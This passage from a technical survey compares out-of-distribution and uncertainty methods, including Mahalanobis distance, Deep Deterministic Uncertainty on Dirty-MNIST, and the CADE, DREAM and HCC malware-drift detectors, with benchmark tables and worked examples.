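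Li and colleagues measured overlap more directly than Pearce and colleagues had. They used labeled examples to train a linear classifier to separate familiar embeddings from OOD ones. Real detectors don't have labeled examples of future drift, so Li and colleagues treat this classifier as a stand-in for the best achievable result. Even this classifier did not fully separate the two groups on difficult OOD datasets. They showed why in a smaller experiment, in which they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

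But overlap didn't explain all the failures of the distance score. Keeping only the directions in the embedding that best separated a particular OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. For the vision transformers, this closed almost the entire gap to the linear classifier. Part of what Pearce and colleagues attributed to overlap could therefore have been a similar problem, in which irrelevant directions obscure useful ones. This finding is hard to use to build a better detector, because the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, and an engineer can't know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

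The 2025 results also show that pre-training doesn't always produce near-perfect scores. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pre-trained on images from across the internet. The linear classifier's AUROC was still more than 0.05 short of 1 when separating ImageNet from similar images of other classes. This shortfall shrank very slowly as models got larger. Pre-training seems to help most when the unfamiliar images are plainly different from the familiar ones, as satellite photographs are from pictures of pets.

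The weakness also appears in text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right on 96 percent of familiar examples. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar examples also accepted more than 95 percent of sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI. The scores were therefore no better than chance at distinguishing SNLI pairs from familiar ones. However, SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of those confident predictions may have been correct.

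## Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar images: two causes of low confidence

A digit classifier can have low confidence because an input is ambiguous, such as a scrawl that resembles both a 4 and a 9, or because it is unfamiliar, such as a photograph of a shoe, which resembles no digit. Softmax confidence can be 0.5 in both cases.

Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguity aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2023) distinguishes the two by the effect of more training data. Epistemic uncertainty about an input is high if the model has seen nothing like it, and falls once we add similar inputs to the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty remains, because more scrawls of the same shape would still be 4s in some cases and 9s in others. Aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs from the training distribution,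 since there is no correct probability that a shoe is a 4.

The usual measure of ambiguity is the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 0.69 when two classes share it equally. In an ensemble of networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts. One is the average entropy of the individual networks, which reflects ambiguity. The other is the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Two networks are enough to show the difference:

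| Input | Network A | Network B | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scrawl | 4 or 9, equally likely | 4 or 9, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar image | certainly 4 | certainly 9 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Each network in the ensemble is certain about the unfamiliar image. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have about the same total entropy but an ensemble disagrees more about one of them, some of its networks must have lower softmax entropy on that input than on the other. So wherever disagreement is a good sign of unfamiliarity, a single network's softmax entropy can't be a fully reliable sign of it.

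An example with five networks trained on points along a line illustrates this. The two classes overlap around −4 and 4, and all five networks had high entropy there. Between −2 and 2, where the networks disagreed, their individual entropies ranged from low to high.

### Two scores from one network

Training an ensemble takes several times the compute of training one network. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) instead uses a single network, with a density score to measure how unfamiliar an input is and softmax entropy to measure how ambiguous it is.

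The network is an ordinary softmax classifier, but its design should keep distances meaningful in the embedding. The aim is to prevent familiar and unfamiliar embeddings from overlapping, a problem that Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse. They want the distance between any two embeddings to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h₁ − h₂‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

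The lower bound keeps the embeddings of different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents a small change to an input from moving its embedding far. To encourage both, DDU uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. If a layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, adding its input to its output leaves two points that were 1 apart between 0.5 and 1.5 apart. This guarantee requires a limit below 1, but the digit experiment used a limit of 3, so only the experiment's results can support the claim that distances were preserved there.

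After training, one pass over the training data is enough to fit a Gaussian to each class's embeddings. With μ_c and Σ_c as the mean and covariance of class c, and π_c as its share of the training data, the density of an embedding h is

q(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

This is a mixture of Gaussians with separate covariance matrices, like the density score of Pearce and colleagues. It requires no OOD examples.

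DDU first checks the density of a new input. If the density is lower than that of 99 percent of the training data, DDU classes the input as unfamiliar and disregards its softmax output. Otherwise, it classes the input as ambiguous if the softmax entropy is high and as clear if the entropy is low.

The Gaussians could also supply the class probabilities, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Replacing the softmax layer this way on CIFAR-10 barely changed accuracy but raised the expected calibration error from 2.3 to 4.1 percent. The parameters that best describe where the embeddings lie are generally not the ones that give the best class probabilities.

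### The ambiguous-digit experiment

Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous images, so Mukhoti and colleagues made some. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, to blend the codes of two different MNIST digits. They then drew several labels for each blend at random from the softmax probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers. They discarded images on which the classifiers disagreed strongly, since these were probably junk, and balanced the rest to cover a wide range of entropies. The resulting dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST is an equal mix of Ambiguous-MNIST and ordinary MNIST.

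They trained three new networks on Dirty-MNIST and used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data.

| Network | OOD AUROC, softmax entropy | OOD AUROC, density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy separated clear digits from the more ambiguous ones, but the entropies of clothing images overlapped heavily with those of ambiguous digits. Density in the ResNet separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, but overlapped for clear and ambiguous digits. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) also reports that entropy fails to separate Dirty-MNIST from Fashion-MNIST efficiently.

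The two weaker density results show that fitting Gaussians isn't enough. However, only the ResNet had residual connections and spectral normalization, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD data, density in a network with residual connections had an AUROC of 0.961 without spectral normalization and 0.979 with it. In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the figures were 0.893 and 0.896. Residual connections may therefore account for more of the improvement than spectral normalization, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

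The way the digits were made favors softmax entropy as a measure of ambiguity. Classifiers supplied the labels, and their entropy guided the selection of images, so high entropy from new classifiers is unsurprising. People might find different images ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), which collected human labels for such digits, also found 1,392 duplicates among 12,000 Ambiguous-MNIST images. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) nevertheless describes Dirty-MNIST as the primary community standard for evaluating both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian networks.

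Mukhoti and colleagues also checked whether the scores change with more data as the definitions require. As the training set grew from 1 to 10 percent of Dirty-MNIST, density rose sharply while average entropy showed no consistent trend. Part of the rise in density is probably an artifact, because 1 percent of the data is about 120 images per class, too few to estimate a stable covariance matrix if the embedding has 512 entries, as is usual for a ResNet-18. The same pattern on CIFAR-10 is better evidence, because density kept rising between 20 and 100 percent of the data, when each class had at least 1,000 images.

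Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty wastes labels in active learning, where a person labels the inputs that seem most informative and the model is then retrained. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 clean digits and added five at a time from a pool of 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing the digits with the lowest density brought test accuracy to 70 percent with 240 labels, while choosing those with the highest softmax entropy never brought it much above 50 percent. With a pool of clean digits, choosing by density reached 90 percent accuracy with 160 labels, compared with 245 for entropy.

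### Results on standard image datasets

The main OOD experiments used CIFAR and ImageNet photographs without added ambiguity. The table compares DDU with the softmax entropy of a single network and with both ensemble scores. The ensembles had five networks for CIFAR and three for ImageNet.

| Trained on | OOD data | Softmax entropy | DDU density | Ensemble, total entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
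|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN house numbers | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.624 |

DDU beat softmax entropy in every row and was roughly level with the ensembles or ahead of them, while using only a single network. But its lead over softmax entropy was only 0.02 to 0.04 in four of the six rows. The large gap on ImageNet calls for some caution, because the makers of ImageNet-O chose images that a ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence, and this row also used a ResNet-50. With VGG-16 instead, DDU's density score reached only 0.543, and both ensemble scores were better.

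### How much ambiguity real data contain

Pearce and colleagues object that Mukhoti and colleagues make strong claims about softmax confidence while focusing on highly ambiguous tasks. Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous images that could be mistaken for unfamiliar ones based on softmax confidence.

Mukhoti and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that if one kind of uncertainty is known to be low, total entropy is a good measure of the other, which they say explains why entropy does well on curated benchmarks. In a footnote about a paper that defends softmax confidence, apparently the one by Pearce and colleagues, they correctly reply that density did better in that paper's experiments too. The two groups therefore disagree more about which data matter than about the measurements.

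Datasets with several human labels per image show how common ambiguity is. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They split a model's expected loss into an aleatoric part, which even the best possible predictor would incur, and the excess, which they call regret. With log loss, the aleatoric part was typically about 31 percent of the total on CIFAR-10H. On a group of real-world datasets, including plankton and microscope images, the median was about 41 percent for models trained on one label per image.

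When a deployed classifier's classes overlap, its inputs are therefore more like those in the Dirty-MNIST experiment than like clean digits. Some familiar inputs will belong near the decision boundary, and low confidence won't distinguish them from unfamiliar ones. The experiment exaggerates this problem because half of the images in Dirty-MNIST come from the ambiguous set. It also makes unfamiliar inputs seem easier to detect than they are, because it uses images of clothing, which look nothing like digits.

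This confusion does less harm in failure detection, however, because predictions on ambiguous inputs are often wrong, and a density score does not detect these errors when the density is high. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best score for reducing errors among accepted predictions is the total risk, which weights the aleatoric and epistemic parts equally. Softmax entropy is useful here because it flags ambiguous inputs, but it misses some unfamiliar ones. Separating the causes matters when they require different responses, such as taking a clearer picture of an ambiguous object or collecting labels for an unfamiliar one.

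### Tests of the separation in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers examine whether existing methods can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper about language-model agents, argues that an exact split is impossible. It cites a 2024 benchmark in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from an ImageNet ensemble were almost perfectly correlated. The two kinds of estimate were also about equally good at detecting OOD inputs and at predicting human labeling noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) similarly reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two estimates in one of its models.

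A correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates doesn't prove that the method has failed, because the true quantities may be correlated too. Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the true quantities on CIFAR-10H. A better test changes one kind of uncertainty and leaves the other alone. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) uses this approach. It retrains models with less data to raise epistemic uncertainty and with shuffled labels to raise aleatoric uncertainty, then correlates each estimate with the resulting loss of accuracy.

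For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the loss from reduced data and almost none (0.015) with the loss from shuffled labels. The aleatoric estimate correlated almost perfectly with the loss from shuffled labels, but its correlation with the loss from reduced data also had a magnitude of 0.95. Only the epistemic estimate therefore separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Neither estimate did so for networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. These results are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show how well the estimates work for individual inputs. The tests covered ensembles and other Bayesian methods, but not DDU.

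Human labels can be used to test uncertainty scores on individual inputs. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared an aleatoric and an epistemic score with annotators' disagreement about facial expressions. The aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.657 with disagreement, but the epistemic score was also correlated with it, at 0.586. Using both scores still helped, because ambiguous faces tended to have high aleatoric scores and OOD images high epistemic ones, whereas a threshold on a single score grouped them together.

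Paplhám and colleagues are less encouraging about the benefit. They tested fourteen methods, including DDU, and found that success at OOD detection only weakly predicted success at identifying regret. On CIFAR-10H, the methods' rankings on these two tasks had a correlation of 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. On two datasets where total risk and regret clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4 and 9 percent closer to the optimum than using the better estimate alone.

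DDU's constraint on distances has more support. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the features of 13 real tabular datasets and generated outcomes from known processes, so they could calculate the true uncertainty. For four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalization raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values by 0.10 to 0.11. Stronger ordinary regularization raised it by at most half as much. These were regression tasks, and DDU was not among the methods.

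Wizgall and colleagues also trained models on white wines and used red wines as the OOD data. Mahalanobis distance alone detected the red wines with an AUROC of 0.98. They then compared only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, so distance could no longer distinguish them. The best method, an ensemble, reached 0.67. A classifier trained on labeled examples of both wines scored 0.95, so the red wines still had distinctive combinations of features.

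## CADE: distance to class centres as a sign of malware drift

Malware classifiers constantly face unfamiliar inputs because attackers keep changing their programs to evade detection. The antivirus company Kaspersky reports in *The number of the year* (2025) that its systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day that year. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 report by the security company FireEye in which 41 percent of malware families (groups of related malicious programs) were new.

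Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malware drift. In the first, a new family appears, and a classifier that names families has no correct label for it. In the second, called in-class evolution, a known family or harmless software changes so much that the classifier can easily mislabel it.

New families can also hurt a classifier that only separates malicious apps from harmless ones. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, studied such a classifier on Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained it on the first six months, and for each later month they trained a second classifier on the same data plus half of that month's apps. They then compared the two on the other half to find what the original classifier was missing. Most of the drop in performance came from the rise of two families, Airpush and Dnotua, while changes in harmless apps had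 little effect. To simplify the analysis, they kept only the five largest families, so the result may understate the combined effect of many small ones.

Analysts can label only a small share of incoming apps, so they need a score to decide which to examine. Yang and colleagues argue against using softmax confidence because it only compares the known families with one another. CADE instead measures how far an app is from each family.

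### Training the contrastive autoencoder

Distances between apps' raw features tend not to be very informative because there are so many features. In the main experiment, each app had 1,340 after filtering, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. CADE therefore trains a network, separate from the classifier, to compute a shorter embedding in which distance reflects family membership.

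The network is an autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses the 1,340 features of an app x into an embedding of seven numbers, and the other half, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the features from them. If x̂ is the reconstruction, training minimizes

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · average of [(1 − y) d² + y · max(0, m − d)²]

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction loss, which penalizes embeddings that lose information about the app. The rest is the contrastive loss, which applies to pairs of training apps. Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, and y is 0 if the apps belong to the same family and 1 if they don't. The margin m is the distance beyond which the loss stops pushing apps from different families apart, and λ sets the weight of the contrastive loss.

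Yang and colleagues used m = 10 and λ = 0.1. Two apps from the same family at distance 3 add 3² = 9 to the sum inside the brackets, so training pulls them together. Two apps from different families at the same distance add (10 − 3)² = 49, so training pushes them apart. They add nothing once they are at least 10 apart.

Each family should then form a tight cluster, with empty space between the clusters. But the loss doesn't force the embeddings of a new family into that space, so they may still overlap with a known family's cluster.

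### The score and its cut-off

After training, CADE measures the distance from a new app to each class's centroid, the mean of that class's embeddings. Yang and colleagues used centroids rather than the nearest training samples because a few outliers in the training data could easily distort nearest-sample distances.

Some classes are more spread out than others, so a single distance threshold wouldn't suit them all. CADE adjusts for this with the median absolute deviation (MAD). For class c, let med_c be the median distance of its training samples from their centroid. Then

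MAD_c = 1.4826 · median of |d − med_c|

where d runs over the same training distances. The constant makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the distances follow a normal distribution. If five samples lie at distances 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3 and 3.5, the median is 2.0. The deviations from it are 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 1.5, and their median is 0.3, so the MAD is 0.44. Moving the last sample from 3.5 to 35 would greatly increase the standard deviation but leave the MAD unchanged.

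CADE's native score, meaning the one in the original publication, is

A = min over c of |d_c − med_c| / MAD_c

where d_c is the new app's distance to the centroid of class c. CADE flags the app as drifting if A is above 3.5, a conventional threshold for outliers. An app therefore counts as familiar if its distance is ordinary for at least one class.

CADE uses the MAD to decide which apps to flag, but ranks the flagged apps for the analyst by their plain distance to the nearest centroid. Suppose one app is at distance 4 from the centroid of a tight class with a median distance of 1 and a MAD of 0.25, which gives a score of 12. Another is at distance 6 from the centroid of a loose class with a median of 3 and a MAD of 0.8, which gives 3.75. The analyst sees the second app first, although its score is much lower.

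### A worked example

In a simple example, two classes have centroids at −2 and 2 on a line, and each class has a median distance to its centroid of 2 and a MAD of 0.5. To compare CADE with softmax confidence, the example assumes that the classifier uses the same embedding as CADE, though in practice it has its own. The classifier's decision boundary is at 0, and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 2.

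| Position | Distance to nearer centroid | Distance to other centroid | CADE score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the midpoint | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4, on the outer side of a class | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| 12, far outside | 10 | 14 | 16 | above 0.9999 |
| 1.8, almost on a centroid | 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.97 |

The midpoint is at the median distance from both centroids, so it gets the lowest possible CADE score. It is also on the decision boundary, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong if its boundary is accurate. CADE gives the same score to the point at 4, which the classifier labels with near certainty. CADE clearly flags the point at 12, even though softmax confidence there is almost 1.

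The point at 1.8 is a side effect of taking the absolute value. Each class accepts distances within 3.5 MADs of its median, here from 0.25 to 3.75, so CADE also flags anything closer to the centroid than 0.25. This should seldom matter, because few points lie so near the center of a cluster in seven dimensions. If the class were a seven-dimensional Gaussian with equal spread in every dimension and a median distance of 2, fewer than one sample in 100,000 would be within 0.25 of the centroid. Such an app would also be at the bottom of the analyst's list.

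The midpoint between two centroids scores zero only if the two classes touch. The contrastive loss discourages this by penalizing pairs from different classes that are less than 10 apart. With centroids 10 apart, a median distance of 1 and a MAD of 0.25, the midpoint would be 5 from each centroid and score 16. CADE therefore misses ambiguous apps mainly where training has failed to separate two classes, which is also where a classifier is likely to confuse them.

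### Detecting families absent from training

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on two public datasets. They took 3,317 apps in eight families from the Drebin collection of Android malware, with 132 samples in the smallest family. They also took 130,702 connections from the IDS2018 collection of network traffic. Each connection was either harmless or one of three types of attack: password guessing, flooding a machine with requests, or infiltration through an email attachment.

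Each run left one family or attack out of the training data and added it to the test data. CADE then had to distinguish its samples from test samples of the known classes. On Drebin, the training apps were older than the test apps from the same families, as they would be in real use.

The CADE paper simulates an analyst inspecting samples in the order CADE ranks them. Precision is the share of inspected samples that belong to the unseen class, and recall is the share of unseen-class samples that the analyst has found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Inspection effort is the number of samples inspected divided by the number of unseen-class samples in the test data.

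Yang and colleagues also compared CADE with an ordinary autoencoder of the same design but without the contrastive loss, and with Transcend, an earlier drift detector. Transcend computes what share of a family's training samples fit the family no better than the new sample does. They used softmax probability as Transcend's measure of fit, but didn't test plain softmax confidence.

| Method | F1, Drebin | Effort, Drebin | F1, IDS2018 | Effort, IDS2018 |
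|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.72 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| CADE | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

When Iconosys was the unseen family, the first 150 apps on CADE's list included almost all the Iconosys test samples, and more than 97 percent of those 150 apps were Iconosys. With Transcend, the analyst had to inspect 350 apps to find most of the family, and over half of them were not Iconosys. Transcend's results also varied widely. Its average F1 on IDS2018 was low, but its F1 was nearly 1 when the flooding attack was the unseen class.

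The ordinary autoencoder is the more informative comparison because it shows how much the contrastive loss contributes. It detected nothing with the usual cut-off of 3.5, so Yang and colleagues lowered its cut-off to 0 and relied on the ranking. Distance to a class center is evidently a poor sign of drift unless training has made the classes compact.

The F1 scores overstate how well all three methods would work in practice, because Yang and colleagues report the highest F1 at any point in the list, and a real analyst wouldn't know when to stop. CADE's results on network traffic also depended on the margin m, which an engineer can't tune on attacks that don't exist yet. The average F1 was 0.72 at m = 5, 0.96 at 10, 0.77 at 15 and 0.98 at 20. On Drebin, it stayed between 0.91 and 0.96.

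A larger test used 20,613 malicious Windows programs from the security company Blue Hexagon. Yang and colleagues trained on the most common families up to January 10, 2020 and tested on the following month, which contained at least 155 unseen families in each setting.

| Families in training | F1 | Unseen families detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

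Performance fell as the number of known families grew, mainly because some new variants of known families lay farther from the training data than the unseen families did. Yang and colleagues counted these variants as false alarms. The same problem arose on Drebin when FakeInstaller was the unseen family. In that test, the training data contained few early samples of two other families, GingerMaster and Plankton, and CADE flagged many of their later variants.

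### New families and wrong predictions

These tests measure how well CADE finds new families, which is OOD detection. The code's documentation describes CADE's target as "a specific type of concept drift (i.e., previously unseen families)". Finding unseen families catches some mistakes of a classifier that has to name the family, but the tests don't count finding mistakes on known families as a success.

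If a test set contained 100 apps from a new family and 50 misclassified apps from known families, a score that ranked only the 100 new apps at the top would get an F1 of 1, even though it would miss a third of the classifier's errors. Ranking all 150 errors at the top in random order would give an F1 of about 0.8, because the 50 misclassified apps would count as false alarms.

The difference is greater for a classifier that only separates malicious apps from harmless ones, because it may well label an app from a new family correctly. Later researchers have still used CADE's score to choose apps for labeling and to rank a malware detector's errors.

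Yang and colleagues trained such a classifier on Drebin and tested it on Marvin, a slightly newer collection of Android apps, where its F1 was 0.70. They then labeled some Marvin apps, added them to the training data and retrained. The F1 rose to 0.92 with 150 apps chosen by CADE, compared with 0.74 with 150 chosen by Transcend. This suggests that CADE picks useful training examples, but the original classifier may have been right about many of them. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare CADE with choosing apps at random, so part of the gain could come from adding Marvin apps, however they were chosen.

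### Whether a drift score should depend on the classifier

*DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) criticizes CADE because its score depends on the input and the labeled training data, but not on the output of the classifier being monitored. If two classifiers disagree about whether an app is malicious, one must be wrong, yet CADE gives the app the same score for both.

He and colleagues tested this on a neural network that separates malicious Android apps from harmless ones. Their data, from 2015 to 2020, contained 4,410 malicious and 43,641 harmless apps. They counted an app as drifting if the network misclassified it, so their AUROC is a failure AUROC.

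| Score | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.696 | 0.662 | 0.647 |
| CADE | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.594 | 0.487 | 0.645 |

He and colleagues conclude from the averages that a drift detector needs information from the classifier, but a difference of 0.002 is far too small to support that. In the yearly figures, CADE was clearly better until 2018 and clearly worse afterwards, and by 2020 it was slightly worse than chance. They suggest that drift detectors may need regular updates, just as classifiers do.

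Their own detector, DREAM, provides stronger evidence. It keeps CADE's contrastive autoencoder but replaces the distance score with one computed from the classifier's probabilities:

score = −log(softmax confidence) + λ · [−Σ_c p_c(x) log p_c(x̂)]

The first term alone would rank apps exactly as softmax confidence does. The second is high if the classifier's prediction changes when it receives the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the app. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.95 in an app's label. If its confidence in that label is also 0.95 for the reconstruction, the sum in brackets is 0.20. If its confidence falls to 0.55, the sum is 0.61. An unfamiliar app can therefore get a high score despite a confident prediction if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly enough to change the classifier's output.

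DREAM had an average failure AUROC of 0.791 on the same task, well above both CADE and softmax confidence. But DREAM also learned from labels describing each app's behavior, such as stealing private data or sending text messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using the classifier.

He et al. also held out whole families, using Drebin and a newer dataset called Malradar. They tested three classifiers, each with its own kind of input features. CADE performed about as well as DREAM with the simple Drebin features, but its AUROC fell by as much as 26.5 percent with more complex ones. The change in input features must have caused the drop, because neither CADE's score nor the definition of an unseen family depends on the classifier. He et al. instead attribute it to CADE's independence from the classifier. On average, CADE did better than softmax confidence on Malradar and worse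 on Drebin.

Yang and colleagues present CADE's separation from the classifier as an advantage. A company can add CADE to a working malware detector without redesigning it, and CADE needs no examples of future attacks. The separation also makes sense for finding new malware families, since a score based on the classifier's probabilities can be misleading when the classifier is confident but wrong.

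A result from He and colleagues supports this defense. Their classifier based on MaMaDroid, which describes an app by the order in which it calls groups of functions, was less accurate in training than their other two. With this classifier, both softmax confidence and Transcendent, a successor to Transcend that also uses the classifier's probabilities, were poor at detecting unseen families.

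## HCC: choosing which drifted apps to label

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) used active learning to update malware detectors every month and compared rules for choosing which apps to label. When a detector was trained on one year of data and not updated, its F1 score for malicious apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

Their own method, which later papers call HCC, combines a hierarchical contrastive encoder and classifier with a new uncertainty score, the pseudo-loss.

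### An encoder for mostly harmless data

CADE's contrastive loss treats all pairs with different labels alike, whether the two apps come from different malware families or one of them is harmless. Chen and colleagues found that this works badly when about 90 percent of apps are harmless. They trained a CADE-style autoencoder on harmless apps and two malware families, then tested it on a third family, Admogo. The autoencoder placed about half of the Admogo apps in or near the region of harmless apps.

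HCC's loss adds a middle level of similarity. It depends on the distance d between two embeddings and a fixed margin m:

| Pair of training apps | Loss |
|---|---|
| Same malware family | d |
| Both harmless, or malicious but from different families | max(0, d − m) |
| One harmless, one malicious | max(0, 2m − d) |

For each app, training averages the loss within each type of pair and adds the averages. With m = 1, two apps 0.6 apart have a loss of 0.6 if they belong to the same family, 0 if they belong to different malware families, and 1.4 if only one is malicious. Malware should therefore gather in one region, with a tighter cluster for each family, and harmless apps should stay at least 2m away from malware. With this loss, the Admogo apps ended up among the other malware.

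The encoder turns an app's features into an embedding of 128 numbers, and a small network with a softmax output uses the embedding to label the app as harmless or malicious. Chen and colleagues train both together to minimize the contrastive loss plus a weight λ times the usual cross-entropy loss.

### The pseudo-loss

The training loss requires a true label, which a new app doesn't have. The pseudo-loss uses the predicted label instead. The classifier first labels the app, and a search then finds the training apps with the nearest embeddings, whose true labels are available. The score is the loss the app would have if its predicted label were correct:

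pseudo-loss = average of max(0, d − m) over neighbors with the predicted label
+ average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbors with the other label
− λ · log(softmax confidence)

The same-family part of the training loss drops out because the classifier doesn't predict a family.

The first two parts both depend on distances but respond to different things. The invented cases below use m = 0.5 and treat an average over no neighbors as zero.

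| New app | Predicted label | Nearest training apps | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the malware region | Malicious | All malicious, at 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the two regions | Malicious | Half malicious, half harmless, all at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Far from all training data | Malicious | All malicious, at 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| New malware inside the harmless region | Harmless | All harmless, at 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

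Only the first part measures unfamiliarity as CADE does. The second part is high when nearby apps have the opposite label, as is likely near a decision boundary. Neither part detects new malware that lands deep inside the harmless region.

The third part of the pseudo-loss doesn't use distance. Used alone, it ranks apps exactly as softmax confidence does, like the first term of DREAM's score. The pseudo-loss therefore combines distance and softmax information, so better results with it don't show that distance is a better signal than softmax confidence.

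### Comparing the rules on two datasets

The APIGraph dataset has about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, and the AndroZoo dataset has about 100,000 from 2019 to 2021. Chen and colleagues trained on the first year of each, tuned their settings on the next six months and tested on the remaining months. Each month, they chose 50, 100, 200 or 400 apps to label, retrained, and measured performance on the following month. Fifty apps were about 1 percent of a month's total. They used antivirus results in place of analysts' labels.

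The simplest rule chooses the apps with the lowest confidence. Chen and colleagues applied it to a neural network, boosted decision trees and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary. They converted the scores of the last two to values between 0 and 1, so for all three models the rule chose the apps with scores closest to 0.5. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious apps that the detector misses. The table gives results for 200 labels a month.

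| Detector | Rule | FNR, APIGraph | F1, APIGraph | FNR, AndroZoo | F1, AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Confidence | 14.1% | 0.885 | 40.3% | 0.702 |
| Neural network | Confidence | 19.7% | 0.870 | 42.6% | 0.685 |
| Boosted trees | Confidence | 24.7% | 0.827 | 43.0% | 0.673 |
| Linear SVM | CADE's distance | 21.7% | 0.845 | 51.3% | 0.591 |
| Linear SVM on a multiclass network's embeddings | Confidence | 29.5% | 0.741 | 70.3% | 0.395 |
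| HCC | Pseudo-loss | 9.4% | 0.927 | 27.7% | 0.805 |

HCC had the highest F1 at every budget on both datasets. With 50 labels a month, it scored 0.892 on APIGraph, slightly more than the SVM scored with 400 (0.890).

The two rows for a linear SVM on raw features come closest to a direct comparison of confidence and distance. Confidence gave higher F1 scores at all four budgets on both datasets, by 0.035 to 0.160. But Chen and colleagues tuned the SVM for the confidence rule and ran CADE with its published settings.

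### Simple classifiers on learned embeddings

Two of the baselines test whether a detector improves when its classifier uses embeddings instead of raw features. For one, Chen and colleagues trained a multiclass network to recognize each malware family and the harmless class, then trained a linear SVM on the outputs of the network's penultimate layer to separate harmless apps from malicious ones. This SVM did worse than the SVM trained on raw features at every budget on both datasets.

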